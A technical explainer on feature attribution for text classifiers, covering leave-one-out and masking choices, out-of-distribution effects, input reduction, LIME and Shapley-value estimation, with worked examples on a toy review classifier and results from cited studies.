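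In their example, a classifier rated the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun" positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token, the filler that brings short texts up to a standard length, lowered the probability to 0.890. In log-odds, this would give the comma an attribution of 1.75, larger in size than that of "dull" in the example review. Substituting "a" leaves the probability at 0.977. Substituting "not" would lower it to 0.457, but "not" has a likelihood of only 0.002, so it hardly affects the average. Over 500 explanations, words that people had tagged as neutral scored 0.053 on average when the method averaged over substitutes and 0.175 when it used padding.

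This method takes a lot of computation because, for each word, it runs the classifier once for every token in BERT's vocabulary. Ignoring tokens with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 still leaves an average of 791 runs per word, or about 11,000 for the example review. Raising the cut-off to 1 in 1,000 reduces the average to 33, and the scores still have a correlation of 0.993 with those from the full vocabulary.

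Averaging also compares a word with others that might have been in its place, while deletion measures whether the classifier needed the word. Harbecke and Alt explain a classifier's negative prediction for "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending". Deletion gives "forced" a low score because the phrase is still plainly negative without it. Averaging gives it a high score because substitutes such as "warm", "beautiful" and "perfect" switched the prediction to positive.

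The two methods often disagree. Their scores had average correlations of 0.60 and 0.52 on two tasks, and only 0.25 on a third, judging whether sentences are grammatical. The choice of removal function therefore affects the scores, but these correlations don't show which function is right.

Averaging can also miss important words, because the original word is among the substitutes. In "a tour de force", a language model can give "force" a probability near 1. The average is then almost the same as the prediction for the original text, so "force" gets a score near zero even if the classifier relies on it heavily.

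### Why strange inputs are a problem

Most removal functions produce out-of-distribution inputs. A common objection is that when the model's performance falls, nobody can tell whether the missing information or the unusual input caused it. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, find this unconvincing. They argue that for a given trained model, replacing the feature clearly caused the change in output, and that training on such inputs would produce a different model.

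Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to show how the model learned to treat words as evidence, and these explanations partly show something else. When an input is unlike anything in the training data, the model's output depends heavily on things it did not learn from those data. These include the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the order of the training examples, and the model's prior, the tendencies it had before training on the task. An explanation based on such outputs therefore partly reflects the seed and the prior. They call such an explanation "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg for explanations that convey a different kind of information from what people expect.

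One example is a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Masking the word leaves only the mask token, so every attribution is the output for the word minus the output for the mask token. The training data never contained the mask token, so its output reflects the prior and the training settings.

The example review shows what this can do. Suppose the classifier stores a weight for the mask token, which training never changes from its random initial value. Masking a word then replaces its weight with the mask's, so the attribution in log-odds is the difference between the two:

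| Word | True weight | Attribution if the mask's weight is 1 | Attribution if it is −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| moving | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| dull | −1.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| each other word | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Two classifiers that agree on every real review would give the word "but" scores with opposite signs. The ranking of the words stays the same because every score shifts by the same amount. In BERT, the effect of a mask token can depend on the tokens around it, so the ranking may change as well.

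The seed here influences how the model responds to a token that no real review contains. This weakens the argument that a faithful explanation should reflect the seed because the seed helped shape the model. The size of the influence in practice matters more, and we can't determine it from the single-word example.

### Which removal functions disturb a model least

Hase and colleagues compared five removal functions on BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type. They used two tasks, SST2 and SNLI. In SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each task, they trained ten copies of each model with different seeds, removed 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the input tokens at random, and measured how far accuracy fell. Every function removed the same tokens, so the researchers attribute differences in accuracy to how strange each function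 makes the input.

The attention mask and the mask token did best. The better of the two beat the third-best function by up to 1.6 points for BERT on SNLI and 5.5 for RoBERTa. Zero vectors were up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token for BERT on SST2, and dropping tokens was up to 4.7 points worse than the attention mask for RoBERTa. The mask token's success is a little surprising because classifiers never see it in training. Kim and colleagues had left it out of their own comparison for that reason, as they thought it would obviously make the input out-of-distribution. Perhaps BERT retains enough of what it learned about masks before it was trained as a classifier.

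Averaging over substitutes was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best function. This is weak evidence against using it on one word at a time, because a language model has little context for predicting substitutes when half the text is missing. Kim and colleagues stopped one of their own tests at 20 per cent of the tokens for this reason.

### Training on partly removed texts

Choosing a good removal function helped less than changing how the model is trained. Hase and colleagues use counterfactual training, in which the model sees each training text along with a copy that keeps a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the tokens and has the same label. The model can then learn how often each label goes with the remaining words, so removing a word comes closer to not knowing what it was.

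This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. For BERT on SNLI, it raised accuracy on texts with parts removed by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal functions nearly disappeared. Hase and colleagues recommend it to anyone who plans to explain a model by removing features, although they can't guarantee that it eliminates the influence of the seed.

Madsen and colleagues developed the idea further by masking a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in half the examples in each training batch. Across 16 datasets they found no loss of accuracy, though training took up to about twice as long, and some runs of the larger model failed to converge on two artificial tasks.

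Another test masked every token, leaving only the length of the text. A sensible model should then do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. Ordinary classifiers did worse than this baseline, while those trained with masks roughly matched it.

For the retrained model on SST2, they masked tokens in order of their attributions and measured how much more performance fell than with random masking. Leave-one-out scored 51.6 and integrated gradients 31.8. When they ignored the signs of the leave-one-out attributions, so that strong counter-evidence ranked alongside strong support, the result dropped to 16.6. The test favours leave-one-out over integrated gradients because leave-one-out also masks tokens, but this bias can't explain the gap between the signed and unsigned versions.

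Retraining produces a new model, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain a classifier already in use. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) leave the model unchanged and apply a linear correction to its logits to counter missingness bias, a systematic shift towards one class when features are missing. They fit the correction so that predictions on partly removed inputs match the original predictions as closely as possible. In one example of this bias, a classifier changed its diagnosis from "tumor" to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts of a brain scan, although the tumour was still visible.

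In the example with a mask weight of 1, subtracting 1 from the log-odds of every copy with one masked word would restore the true attributions. A copy with five masked words would need a correction of 5, and Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each share of missing features. In their tests, which included a language model on medical exam questions, the method often matched or beat retraining. But it applies the same correction to every copy with the same share of features missing, so it can't repair errors that depend on which word is missing.

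### Cutting a text down to a few words

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) studied continued deletion using input reduction, which repeatedly removes the word with the lowest attribution as long as the prediction stays the same. In the example review, this removes "dull" first, then the eleven neutral words, then "moving", leaving only "superb", with a probability of 0.953.

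With real models, the words that remained were often nonsense. Feng and colleagues tested a model that answered questions about a passage, and they shortened only the question. When they reduced "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", the model gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The shortened questions averaged 2.3 words. People scored 81 on the original questions and 32 on the shortened ones, and they had almost no preference between the shortened questions and questions cut to the same length at random. Feng and colleagues report similar results for sentiment analysis.

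In a question about where the Broncos practised, "Broncos" was the first word removed, and the model stayed confident even though the passage also named another team's practice ground. Feng and colleagues attribute this to models being overconfident on inputs outside the training data. Leave-one-out would give "Broncos" a low score, which Feng and colleagues rightly treat as a fault in the model rather than in the explanation, because the score accurately reflects how little the model used the word.

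Removing words also changed the attributions abruptly. In another question, removing a single low-scoring word moved "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. A leave-one-out explanation therefore may not hold for a text that is one word shorter.

As a remedy, Feng and colleagues trained the models to be as uncertain as possible on the reduced texts. Accuracy on normal questions stayed about the same, and the average reduced question grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words. One question that had been reduced to "Did" was now reduced to "spend Astor money on?". Hase and colleagues do the opposite, training the model to predict the original label from whatever words are left. Unlike Feng and colleagues, they remove words at random. Feng and colleagues also tried their remedy with randomly shortened texts, but it did not help.

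Later work found the same behaviour in newer models. Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, removed the less important half of the tokens from SST2 reviews. RoBERTa kept its prediction for 82.5 per cent of the reviews. One negative review shrank to "a–n won do to franchise", and the probability of "negative" stayed at 99.96 per cent.

In *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020) dispute the usual explanations. Poor calibration and quirks of one dataset don't seem to be the cause. BERT and XLNet, another pretrained model, are generally better calibrated than the older networks, yet their reduced questions were just as short. Models trained on other datasets also did much better on the reduced questions than on randomly shortened ones. Discouraging confidence on reduced questions lowered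 performance on unfamiliar datasets by 2.7 points on average. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the leftover words may carry useful signals that people don't recognise.

Two features of the set-up make the results less strange. First, the passage remains intact, and for 40 per cent of the questions in one dataset the reduced question was empty, so the passage alone was enough to produce the answer. Second, each step removes the word whose absence leaves the model most confident. BERT was more confident on the reduced question than on the original in 85 per cent of cases on that dataset, but this kind of search would tend to produce such increases in any model.

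Other researchers have used input reduction as an explanation method. *Adapt or Get Left Behind* (2019) applies it to classifiers that predict the sentiment towards a particular aspect of a product or service, and never removes the words that name the aspect. It reports that most of the remainders it examined were meaningful. *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning* (2023) replaces words with masks instead of deleting them, and collects the remainders from many texts to look for shortcuts. A remainder shows that a few words are enough for the prediction, but not that the model relied on them alone in the full text. For example, the second review could be reduced to "absolute triumph", even though "pure joy" contributed as much.

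## LIME, a linear model fitted to partly deleted copies of the text

Leave-one-out and input reduction can both miss redundant evidence. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) instead deletes many random combinations of words and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs. A word's coefficient in that model is its attribution. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method for any classifier that a user can run, whatever its internals.

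LIME's explanation is the simple model that minimises the sum of its error on inputs close to the original and a penalty for complexity. For text, the penalty is a cap on the number of words in the explanation.

### The algorithm

Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe what the standard software does with a text of d distinct words:

1. Draw a number s between 1 and d, with every number equally likely.
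2. Choose s of the distinct words at random and delete every occurrence of each.
3. Run the classifier on this copy and record the probability of the class to be explained.
4. Repeat until there are 5,000 copies.
5. Give each copy a weight that depends on how close it is to the original.
6. Fit a ridge regression that predicts the recorded probability from the words present.
7. Show the words with the largest coefficients, positive or negative.

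The weight in step 5 is

weight = exp(−D² / (2ν²)), where D = 1 − √(share of the distinct words kept)

D is the cosine distance between the full text, represented as a list of d ones, and the partly deleted copy, represented as a list with a 1 for each word kept and a 0 for each word deleted. The kernel width ν controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Its default is 0.25, which appears as 25 in the software because the code multiplies distances by 100.

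The example review has eleven distinct words, counting "The" and "the" separately. A copy missing one of them has a weight of 0.98, and a copy missing nine has a weight of 0.07. A copy missing half its words still has a weight of 0.50, so the explanation is only loosely "local".

The regression in step 6 chooses a constant and one coefficient per word to minimise

the sum over copies of weight × (probability − constant − coefficients of the words present)² + λ × the sum of the squared coefficients

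The last term shrinks the coefficients slightly. With the default λ of 1, Mardaoui and Garreau consider it negligible for 5,000 copies of a text with a few dozen distinct words.

According to its documentation, the LIME software by default shows ten words, explains the class with index 1, which may not be the predicted class, and deletes every occurrence of a word at once. Users can instead choose a setting that gives each occurrence its own coefficient and replaces removed words with "UNKWORDZ" or another string they specify. The documentation recommends this setting for classifiers that use word order, such as BERT. DIANNA's *lime_text*, a wrapper around the same software, uses it by default, so two tools that both run "LIME" can explain the same review in different units and with different removal functions.

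### LIME on the example review

The example classifier has eight cases to fit. If all eight have equal weight, a word's coefficient is the average probability with the word minus the average without it. For "superb", these averages are 0.9335 and 0.5464, so its coefficient is 0.387. The coefficients for "moving" and "dull" are 0.254 and −0.183. The constant is 0.511, so the linear model predicts 0.969 for the full review, compared with the classifier's actual probability of 0.971.

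The close match is partly luck. When "dull" is missing, the linear model predicts 1.152, which is too high to be a probability, while the classifier gives 0.993. When "dull" is the only one of the three present, the linear model predicts 0.328 and the classifier gives 0.182.

LIME doesn't weight the eight cases equally. Its default kernel favours copies with few deletions, in which both words of praise are usually present and the probability is nearly saturated. The table shows the scores that LIME approaches as the number of copies grows, calculated from Mardaoui and Garreau's formula without the ridge penalty:

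| Method | superb | moving | dull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights on the eight cases | 0.387 | 0.254 | −0.183 |
| LIME, kernel width 25 (the default) | 0.37 | 0.22 | −0.13 |
| LIME, kernel width 5 | 0.35 | 0.16 | −0.04 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.348 | 0.153 | −0.023 |

As the kernel narrows, the scores approach those of leave-one-out. The classifier gives "dull" half the weight of "superb". The score of "dull" is 47 per cent of that of "superb" in the equally weighted fit, 36 per cent with LIME's default kernel width and about a tenth with a width of 5. With a narrower kernel, the linear model fits the probability near this review more accurately but shows less of the counter-evidence.

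The disagreement comes entirely from saturation. A linear model fitted to the log-odds would recover 3, 2 and −1.5 with any kernel width, because the log-odds are a sum. The Python library ELI5 comes close to this. According to its documentation, the original LIME software fits a regression to the probabilities, whereas ELI5 by default trains a second classifier with cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for predicting class probabilities. That classifier is a logistic regression, so its coefficients are in log-odds.

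### What Mardaoui and Garreau proved

LIME's scores depend on which copies the software draws. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the scores approach fixed values as the number of copies grows. Their theorem requires far more copies than is practical, because the required number includes the factor exp(10/ν²), which is about 10⁶⁹ at the default width ν. In their experiments, however, the scores stayed close to the predicted values over 100 runs with 5,000 copies each, though they varied widely with 50 copies.

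The fixed values are linear in the model, so if a classifier's output is the sum of two models' outputs, its explanation is the sum of their explanations. Similarly, a random forest averages many decision trees, so its explanation is the average of the trees' explanations. A constant output gives every word a score of zero, so in a two-class problem the scores for "negative" are the scores for "positive" with the signs reversed.

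When the kernel is very wide and the text is long, a word's score is about three times the difference between the classifier's average output over copies that contain the word and the mean of these averages for all the words. A word scores highly if the classifier's outputs are unusually high for copies that keep it.

Mardaoui and Garreau also worked out LIME's scores for small decision trees. One tree outputs 1 if a restaurant review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". In a review with all three words, leave-one-out scores each of them zero, because no single deletion changes the output. LIME gives all three clearly positive scores, with the highest for "food". If the fit weighted all the partly deleted copies equally, "food" would score 0.75 and the other two 0.25 each. LIME therefore has an advantage over leave-one-out for texts with redundant evidence.

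For linear models, they assume that the classifier uses TF-IDF values, which are high for words that are frequent in the text but rare elsewhere. A word's score is then about 1.36 times the product of its weight in the model and its TF-IDF value. The factor exceeds 1 because each text's vector of TF-IDF values is rescaled to the same length, so deleting some words increases the values of the rest. The derivation assumes an infinitely wide kernel. The resulting formula matched experiments well at the default width, but less well at a width of 5.

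These results do not account for the word selection in step 7. Mardaoui and Garreau also could not prove that LIME gives a score of zero to words the model ignores, although such a result holds for the version of LIME for tabular data. In the example review, the formula gives the eight neutral words scores that round to zero.

The kernel width is harder to choose than the number of copies. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments, the word "came" had a negative score at a width of about 10 and a positive score at widths above 20. Adding copies can't settle whether the word counts for or against the prediction, because the value the score approaches depends on the width. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width, and they find the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

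### Early tests on known classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any product review, so they knew which words mattered. With 15,000 copies per review, LIME's top ten words included, on average, more than 90 per cent of the words the model used. A greedy method that removed one word at a time did substantially worse on the trees, because removing a single word often had no effect on the prediction. The test did not check whether LIME's scores for the words were the right size.

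They also used LIME to find a fault in a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was 94 per cent accurate on held-out posts, but LIME highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier was only 57.3 per cent accurate. A second classifier, trained after the researchers removed many such words, was less accurate on the newsgroup posts (88.6 per cent) but more accurate on the web pages (69.0 per cent).

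People without expertise in machine learning then looked at explanations of six posts from each classifier, and most correctly chose the second classifier as the better one. This is good evidence that LIME can expose a crude shortcut, but weaker evidence about finer distinctions, such as whether a word scored 0.04 matters more than one scored 0.02.

### An attention classifier

Linear models and small trees are much simpler than BERT. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, analysed a classifier with a single attention layer. It can have several attention heads, which work in parallel and whose outputs it averages, but one head is enough to show the idea. The head gives each token t an attention weight αₜ, and the final layer turns the token's vector into a number uₜ, which is positive if the token favours the positive class. The classifier's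 output is

f = the sum over all tokens of αₜ × uₜ

The output is a raw score, and the classifier predicts "positive" if it is above zero. Lopardo and colleagues derive an exact formula for the gradient with respect to a token's embedding. In this notation it is

gradient for token t = αₜ × (slope of uₜ + (uₜ − f) × slope of the token's attention score)

The softmax function turns the attention score into αₜ. The first slope describes how the token's own number, uₜ, changes with its embedding. The second term arises because more attention on one token leaves less for the others. This shift raises the output f if uₜ is above f and lowers it if uₜ is below.

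Their formula for LIME is an approximation for long texts without repeated tokens and for a wide kernel:

LIME score of token t ≈ 3/2 × (αₜuₜ − αₕuₕ)

Here h is the unknown token that replaces deleted words in their analysis, and αₕ and uₕ are its attention weight and number at the same position. A word therefore scores near zero if the unknown token would have contributed the same amount, even if the word's attention weight is large. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that the replacement token needs to be chosen carefully.

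The factor of 3/2 is probably too high. The proof assumes that every number of deletions is equally likely among the copies that keep a given word. Mardaoui and Garreau had shown that these copies tend to have fewer deletions, and with their probabilities the factor is 1. This doesn't affect the ranking of the words, since the factor is the same for all of them.

The gradient formula above also gives the gradient × input score:

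gradient × input for token t = αₜuₜ + αₜ × (uₜ − f) × the token's attention score

LIME and gradient × input thus share the term αₜuₜ, the token's direct contribution to the output. LIME subtracts the contribution of a replacement from this term, while gradient × input adds the effect of shifting attention between tokens. Deleting a word also shifts attention, but the approximation for LIME omits this effect, so part of the difference between the methods may come from the approximation.

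Both methods account for uₜ, which attention weights alone ignore. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show which words count against the prediction. When Lopardo and colleagues explained the prediction for one review, LIME and gradient × input both gave "questionable" a negative score. Scores based on the length of the gradient, which have no sign, also ranked "questionable" highly, while attention weights ranked "popular" first.

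In experiments by Lopardo and colleagues, the LIME formula agreed well with the software's output, even for texts with repeated words, such as a negative review of 99 tokens. But they warn that in deeper models, such as BERT, approximation errors could build up from layer to layer.

### Checking the local fit

Ribeiro and colleagues recommend showing users an estimate of how well the linear model matches the classifier on the copies. The software returns R², the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the linear model accounts for, and the linear model's prediction for the original text. For the example review, that prediction almost matches the classifier's, but R² is about 0.87 with the default kernel because the linear model misses part of the classifier's behaviour. The prediction alone would therefore make the fit look better than it is.

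The *TextExplainer* tutorial for the ELI5 library measures fit on copies not used to fit the simple model. It reports accuracy, which is the share of copies that both models put in the same class, and Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when their probabilities match exactly. Both measures give more weight to copies close to the original. For a medical post about kidney stones, the accuracy was 0.986 and the divergence was 0.020.

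The tutorial then explains an artificial classifier that labels this post "medical" if it contains "medication" or has an odd number of characters. The explanation highlights "medication" but misses the length rule. Accuracy falls to 0.79 and divergence rises to 0.33, which indicates the problem.

Other failures are harder to detect. For a classifier that used sequences of four or five characters, the divergence was 0.020, as low as in the first example, and the accuracy was 0.92. But deleting whole words could not show which parts of a word the classifier used. In another test, the tutorial's copies differed from the original by at most three characters. Accuracy was 0.999 because almost every copy kept the same label, but the divergence was 0.71. High accuracy can mean that the copies were too similar to test the explanation, so a user should also check whether the classifier's outputs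 varied.

### Repeating the run and changing the kernel

Later studies found that LIME is sensitive to sampling noise, although Ribeiro and colleagues had described it as fairly robust. *S-LIME* (2021) ran it 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset, with the same classifier and settings, and even the order of the top three features varied. More copies would help, but *S-LIME* notes that it is hard to know in advance how many are enough. It proposes adding copies until a statistical test indicates that the selection of features is stable.

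*Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) used 1,000 to 7,000 copies to explain predictions by BERT and two related models. On IMDB film reviews, explanations based on fewer than 4,000 copies changed considerably when the number of copies changed slightly. Some earlier studies had used only 500. According to *BayLIME* (2020), running the classifier takes most of the time, so users who want faster explanations have little choice but to use fewer copies, which makes the scores less consistent.

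A user can measure consistency by running LIME several times with different random seeds. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) calls explanations stable if repeated runs under the same conditions are statistically equal. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), a study of document images, uses a simpler measure that also works for words:

consistency = the average rank correlation between two runs, over all pairs of runs

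This measure can understate the agreement between runs for text. In the example review, eight of the eleven distinct words have scores of almost zero, so their order is random and lowers the correlation, even if the results for the three words that matter are consistent across runs. *BayLIME* points out that rankings also hide how much the scores differ. It is safer to compare the scores of the top few words directly and disregard differences smaller than the spread between runs.

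Users should then repeat the explanation with several kernel widths, such as 10, 25 and 50, because neighbourhoods of different sizes can lead to opposite explanations, as ELI5's documentation warns. If a word's weight changes sign, as it did for "came", users should not present the word as evidence for either class. If only the size of the weight changes, as it does for "dull", saturation is a likely cause, which fitting the log-odds will confirm or rule out.

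### LIME and language models

LIME remains common for classifiers built on language models. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026), a paper on displaying explanations in right-to-left languages, attributes this to LIME's ability to explain any model and its speed compared with exact Shapley values. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) uses LIME as a baseline for finding the words that make a prompt unsafe. It fits each explanation to 1,500 copies of the prompt, keeps the 25 most informative words and converts their scores to yes-or-no labels with a threshold tuned on separate data. Stable explanations of IMDB reviews needed more copies than that, but a short prompt may need fewer than a review.

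LIME is slow mainly because it runs the model thousands of times. Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva (2025), in *PLEX*, measured its running time for four BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. With only 256 copies, explaining a short text took 5.67 seconds on the smaller models. If the number of copies is fixed, a longer text only makes each run slower, so the running time doesn't grow exponentially with the length of the text, contrary to what they say.

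Their alternative trains a small network to predict LIME's scores from BERT's internal vectors, which reduced the time to 0.52 seconds. For emotion classification, the network and LIME ranked the same word first almost 80 per cent of the time, but their top two words overlapped by only 55 per cent. The network also learns any errors in the LIME scores used to train it, so it doesn't make the explanations more faithful.

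*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) changes LIME to delete whole sentences instead of words, which leaves the grammar intact. A text of ten sentences has only 1,024 possible copies, fewer than the 5,000 LIME samples by default, so a user could run all of them and eliminate sampling noise. However, deleting whole sentences can't show which word in a sentence mattered.

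*LIME-LLM* (2026) keeps individual words as the units but has a language model write fluent variants of the text, instead of reducing "The movie was bad" to "movie bad". This should make the inputs more like the text the classifier was trained on. However, Mardaoui and Garreau's theorems assume random deletions, so they don't guarantee that scores from rewritten texts will converge to sensible values.

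## Shapley values, a word's effect averaged over all combinations

LIME's score for "dull" depends on a kernel width that nobody knows how to choose. Shapley values avoid this problem by fixing how much each combination of words counts. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. Here the words are the members, and the classifier's output is the winnings. If we start with an empty text and add the words in random order, a word's Shapley value is the average change in the output when we add that word.

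### The formula and the example

The calculation needs an output for every subset of the words. The value function, v(S), is the classifier's output when only the words in the set S are present. For the example review, v("superb", "dull") is 0.818 and v of the empty text is 0.500. In a text of n words, the Shapley value of word i is

the sum over all sets S without word i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × (v(S with word i) − v(S))

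Here |S| is the number of words in S, and n! is the number of ways to order n words. The fraction in square brackets is the probability that exactly the words in S come before word i in a random order.

The eleven neutral words never change the output, so only the order of the other three matters. "Dull" comes first in two of their six possible orders, last in two, and between the others in two:

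| Words already present | Effect of adding "dull" | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −0.318 | 1/3 | −0.106 |
| superb | −0.135 | 1/6 | −0.022 |
| moving | −0.258 | 1/6 | −0.043 |
| superb, moving | −0.023 | 1/3 | −0.008 |

The products sum to −0.179. The same calculation gives 0.392 for "superb" and 0.258 for "moving". The three scores add up to 0.471, which is the probability for the full review minus the probability for the empty text (0.971 − 0.500).

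Leave-one-out uses only the last row of the table, so it gives "dull" a score of −0.023. The Shapley value also counts the cases in which the probability is not yet saturated. It makes "dull" 46 per cent as important as "superb", close to the true ratio of one half. If we explain the log-odds instead, adding "dull" changes them by −1.5 in every row, so the average is exactly −1.5. The other two words score 3 and 2.

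Shapley values also handle redundant evidence. In the second review, leave-one-out gave "absolute triumph" and "pure joy" only 0.011 each. If we treat each phrase as a single unit, their Shapley values are 0.304 each, and "dull" gets −0.109. Even if the classifier counted strong praise only once, the two phrases would each get 3 in log-odds, whereas leave-one-out would give them zero.

### The axioms

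The usual argument for Shapley values is that they are the only scores that satisfy four axioms for every possible value function:

- Completeness: the scores sum to the output for the full text minus the output for the empty text.
- Symmetry: two words get the same score if adding either one to any set of the other words has the same effect.
- Dummy: a word that never changes the output gets zero, as "but" does in the example.
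- Linearity: if an output is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of their scores.

Sarpong and Commey outline the proof. Suppose a classifier adds 3 to the log-odds only if a text contains all three words of "tour de force". By the dummy axiom, every other word gets zero. By symmetry, the three words get equal scores, and by completeness each score is 1. Any value function is a weighted sum of such all-or-nothing terms, one for each non-empty set of words, so linearity determines all the scores.

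In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee reach the same formula using a property called consistency. Consistency means that if we change a classifier so that "superb" has at least as large an effect as before in every combination of words, the word's score must not fall. They point out that LIME's choice of weights can violate consistency, completeness or both.

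Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, work through a small case with a real model. They asked a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another to assign a company description to one of six industries. They explained only two words, so four versions of the text were enough:

| Description | Probability of technology | Probability of finance |
|---|---|---|
| "a leading marketplace" | 0.24 | 0.16 |
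| "a leading AI marketplace" | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| "a leading lending marketplace" | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| "a leading AI lending marketplace" | 0.56 | 0.33 |

Adding "AI" raises the probability of technology by 0.58 without "lending" and by 0.51 with it, so its Shapley value is 0.545. "Lending" gets −0.225. For finance, "AI" gets −0.31 and "lending" gets 0.48. By linearity, we can subtract the finance scores from the technology scores to explain why the model predicts technology rather than finance. "AI" contributes 0.855 to the difference and "lending" contributes −0.705. Together, the two words widen technology's lead by 0.15.

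Each class needs its own explanation. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) proves that a method must break at least one axiom if it lets the outputs for one class influence the scores for another.

A word's Shapley value still depends on its neighbours. Chen and Guo also explained the output of FinBERT, a version of BERT for financial text, using the probability of "positive" minus that of "negative" as the score. In a sentence about "strong earnings", "strong" got 0.95 and "earnings" 0.05. When they replaced "strong" with "stable", "stable" got 0.57 and "earnings" rose to 0.34. They suggest that "stable" means little until the reader knows what is stable.

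Some of their interpretations go further than the scores allow. In a sentence about Tesla, "gross margin" scored 0.12 and "earnings" 0.04, and they attribute the difference to Tesla's heavy investment and rapid growth. But the scores only show that "gross margin" affected FinBERT's output more than "earnings" did, not that FinBERT has learned anything about Tesla's finances.

### Estimating the scores

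An exact calculation runs the classifier on all 2ⁿ subsets of a text's n words. That is 16,384 runs for the example review and about a million for a text of 20 words, which is roughly the practical limit according to Sarpong and Commey. Longer texts require an estimate.

Permutation sampling follows the definition directly:

1. Put the words in a random order.
2. Start with the empty text and add the words in that order, running the classifier after each one.
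3. Record how much each word changed the output.
4. Repeat with new orders and average each word's changes.

If the words are added in the order "moving", "dull", "superb", the probability goes from 0.500 to 0.881, then to 0.622 and then to 0.971. The changes are 0.381, −0.258 and 0.348. They sum to 0.471, as they would in any other order, because the intermediate values cancel. Completeness therefore holds after a single order, even though the individual scores may be far from the exact Shapley values. With 100 orders, or about 1,300 runs for the fourteen-word review, the typical error for "dull" would be 0.013.

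KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, is a regression like LIME's, but with weights that make its coefficients equal the Shapley values. If a copy of the text keeps s of the n words, its weight is

(n − 1) / (C(n, s) × s × (n − s))

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words out of n. The weight is infinite for the empty text and the full text, so the linear model has to match the classifier exactly on both. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) treats these as two exact constraints on the regression, and also derives an unbiased version of the estimator.

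With only the three words that count, all six partial copies have the same weight, so KernelSHAP differs from the equally weighted fit in the LIME section only in its two constraints. That fit gave scores of 0.387, 0.254 and −0.183, which add up to about 0.013 less than the required total. KernelSHAP adds a third of the shortfall to each score, which gives 0.392, 0.258 and −0.179.

For longer texts, the weights themselves differ greatly from LIME's. The table compares the total influence of all copies of a given length, with each of the fourteen words treated as a separate feature. Only the ratios within a column matter:

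| Words kept, out of 14 | KernelSHAP | LIME, default kernel width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 13 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

KernelSHAP gives the most weight to copies that are almost empty or almost complete. As *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* explains, the effect of a single feature is easiest to see in those copies. LIME gives almost no weight to the almost empty copies, in which "dull" has its largest effect. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that replacing LIME's kernel with the Shapley kernel significantly changes how a model's non-linear effects are credited to its features.

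KernelSHAP uses its runs efficiently because every run helps to estimate all the scores at once, as *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) notes. In the 2016 comparison, regression was much more accurate than sampling orders for two decision trees, one with 10 features and one that used only 3 of its 100 features.

The advantage is less clear for text. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, explained a BERT classifier's predictions for 500 Yelp reviews several times, with different random seeds:

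| Method | Seconds per review | Tokens shared by two runs' top five |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 copies | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 copies | 33 | 2.5 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 copies | 123 | 3.7 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 184 | 3.4 |

The whole ranking was more stable with permutation sampling, with an average rank correlation of 0.84 between runs, compared with 0.63 for KernelSHAP with 8,000 copies. On a second task, judging how two sentences relate, the two methods were about equally stable and KernelSHAP was faster. Earlier studies had typically used between 25 and 2,000 copies, so some of their published highlights probably depended heavily on the random seed. Rankings were less stable for longer texts, and the decline was already noticeable at 20 tokens.

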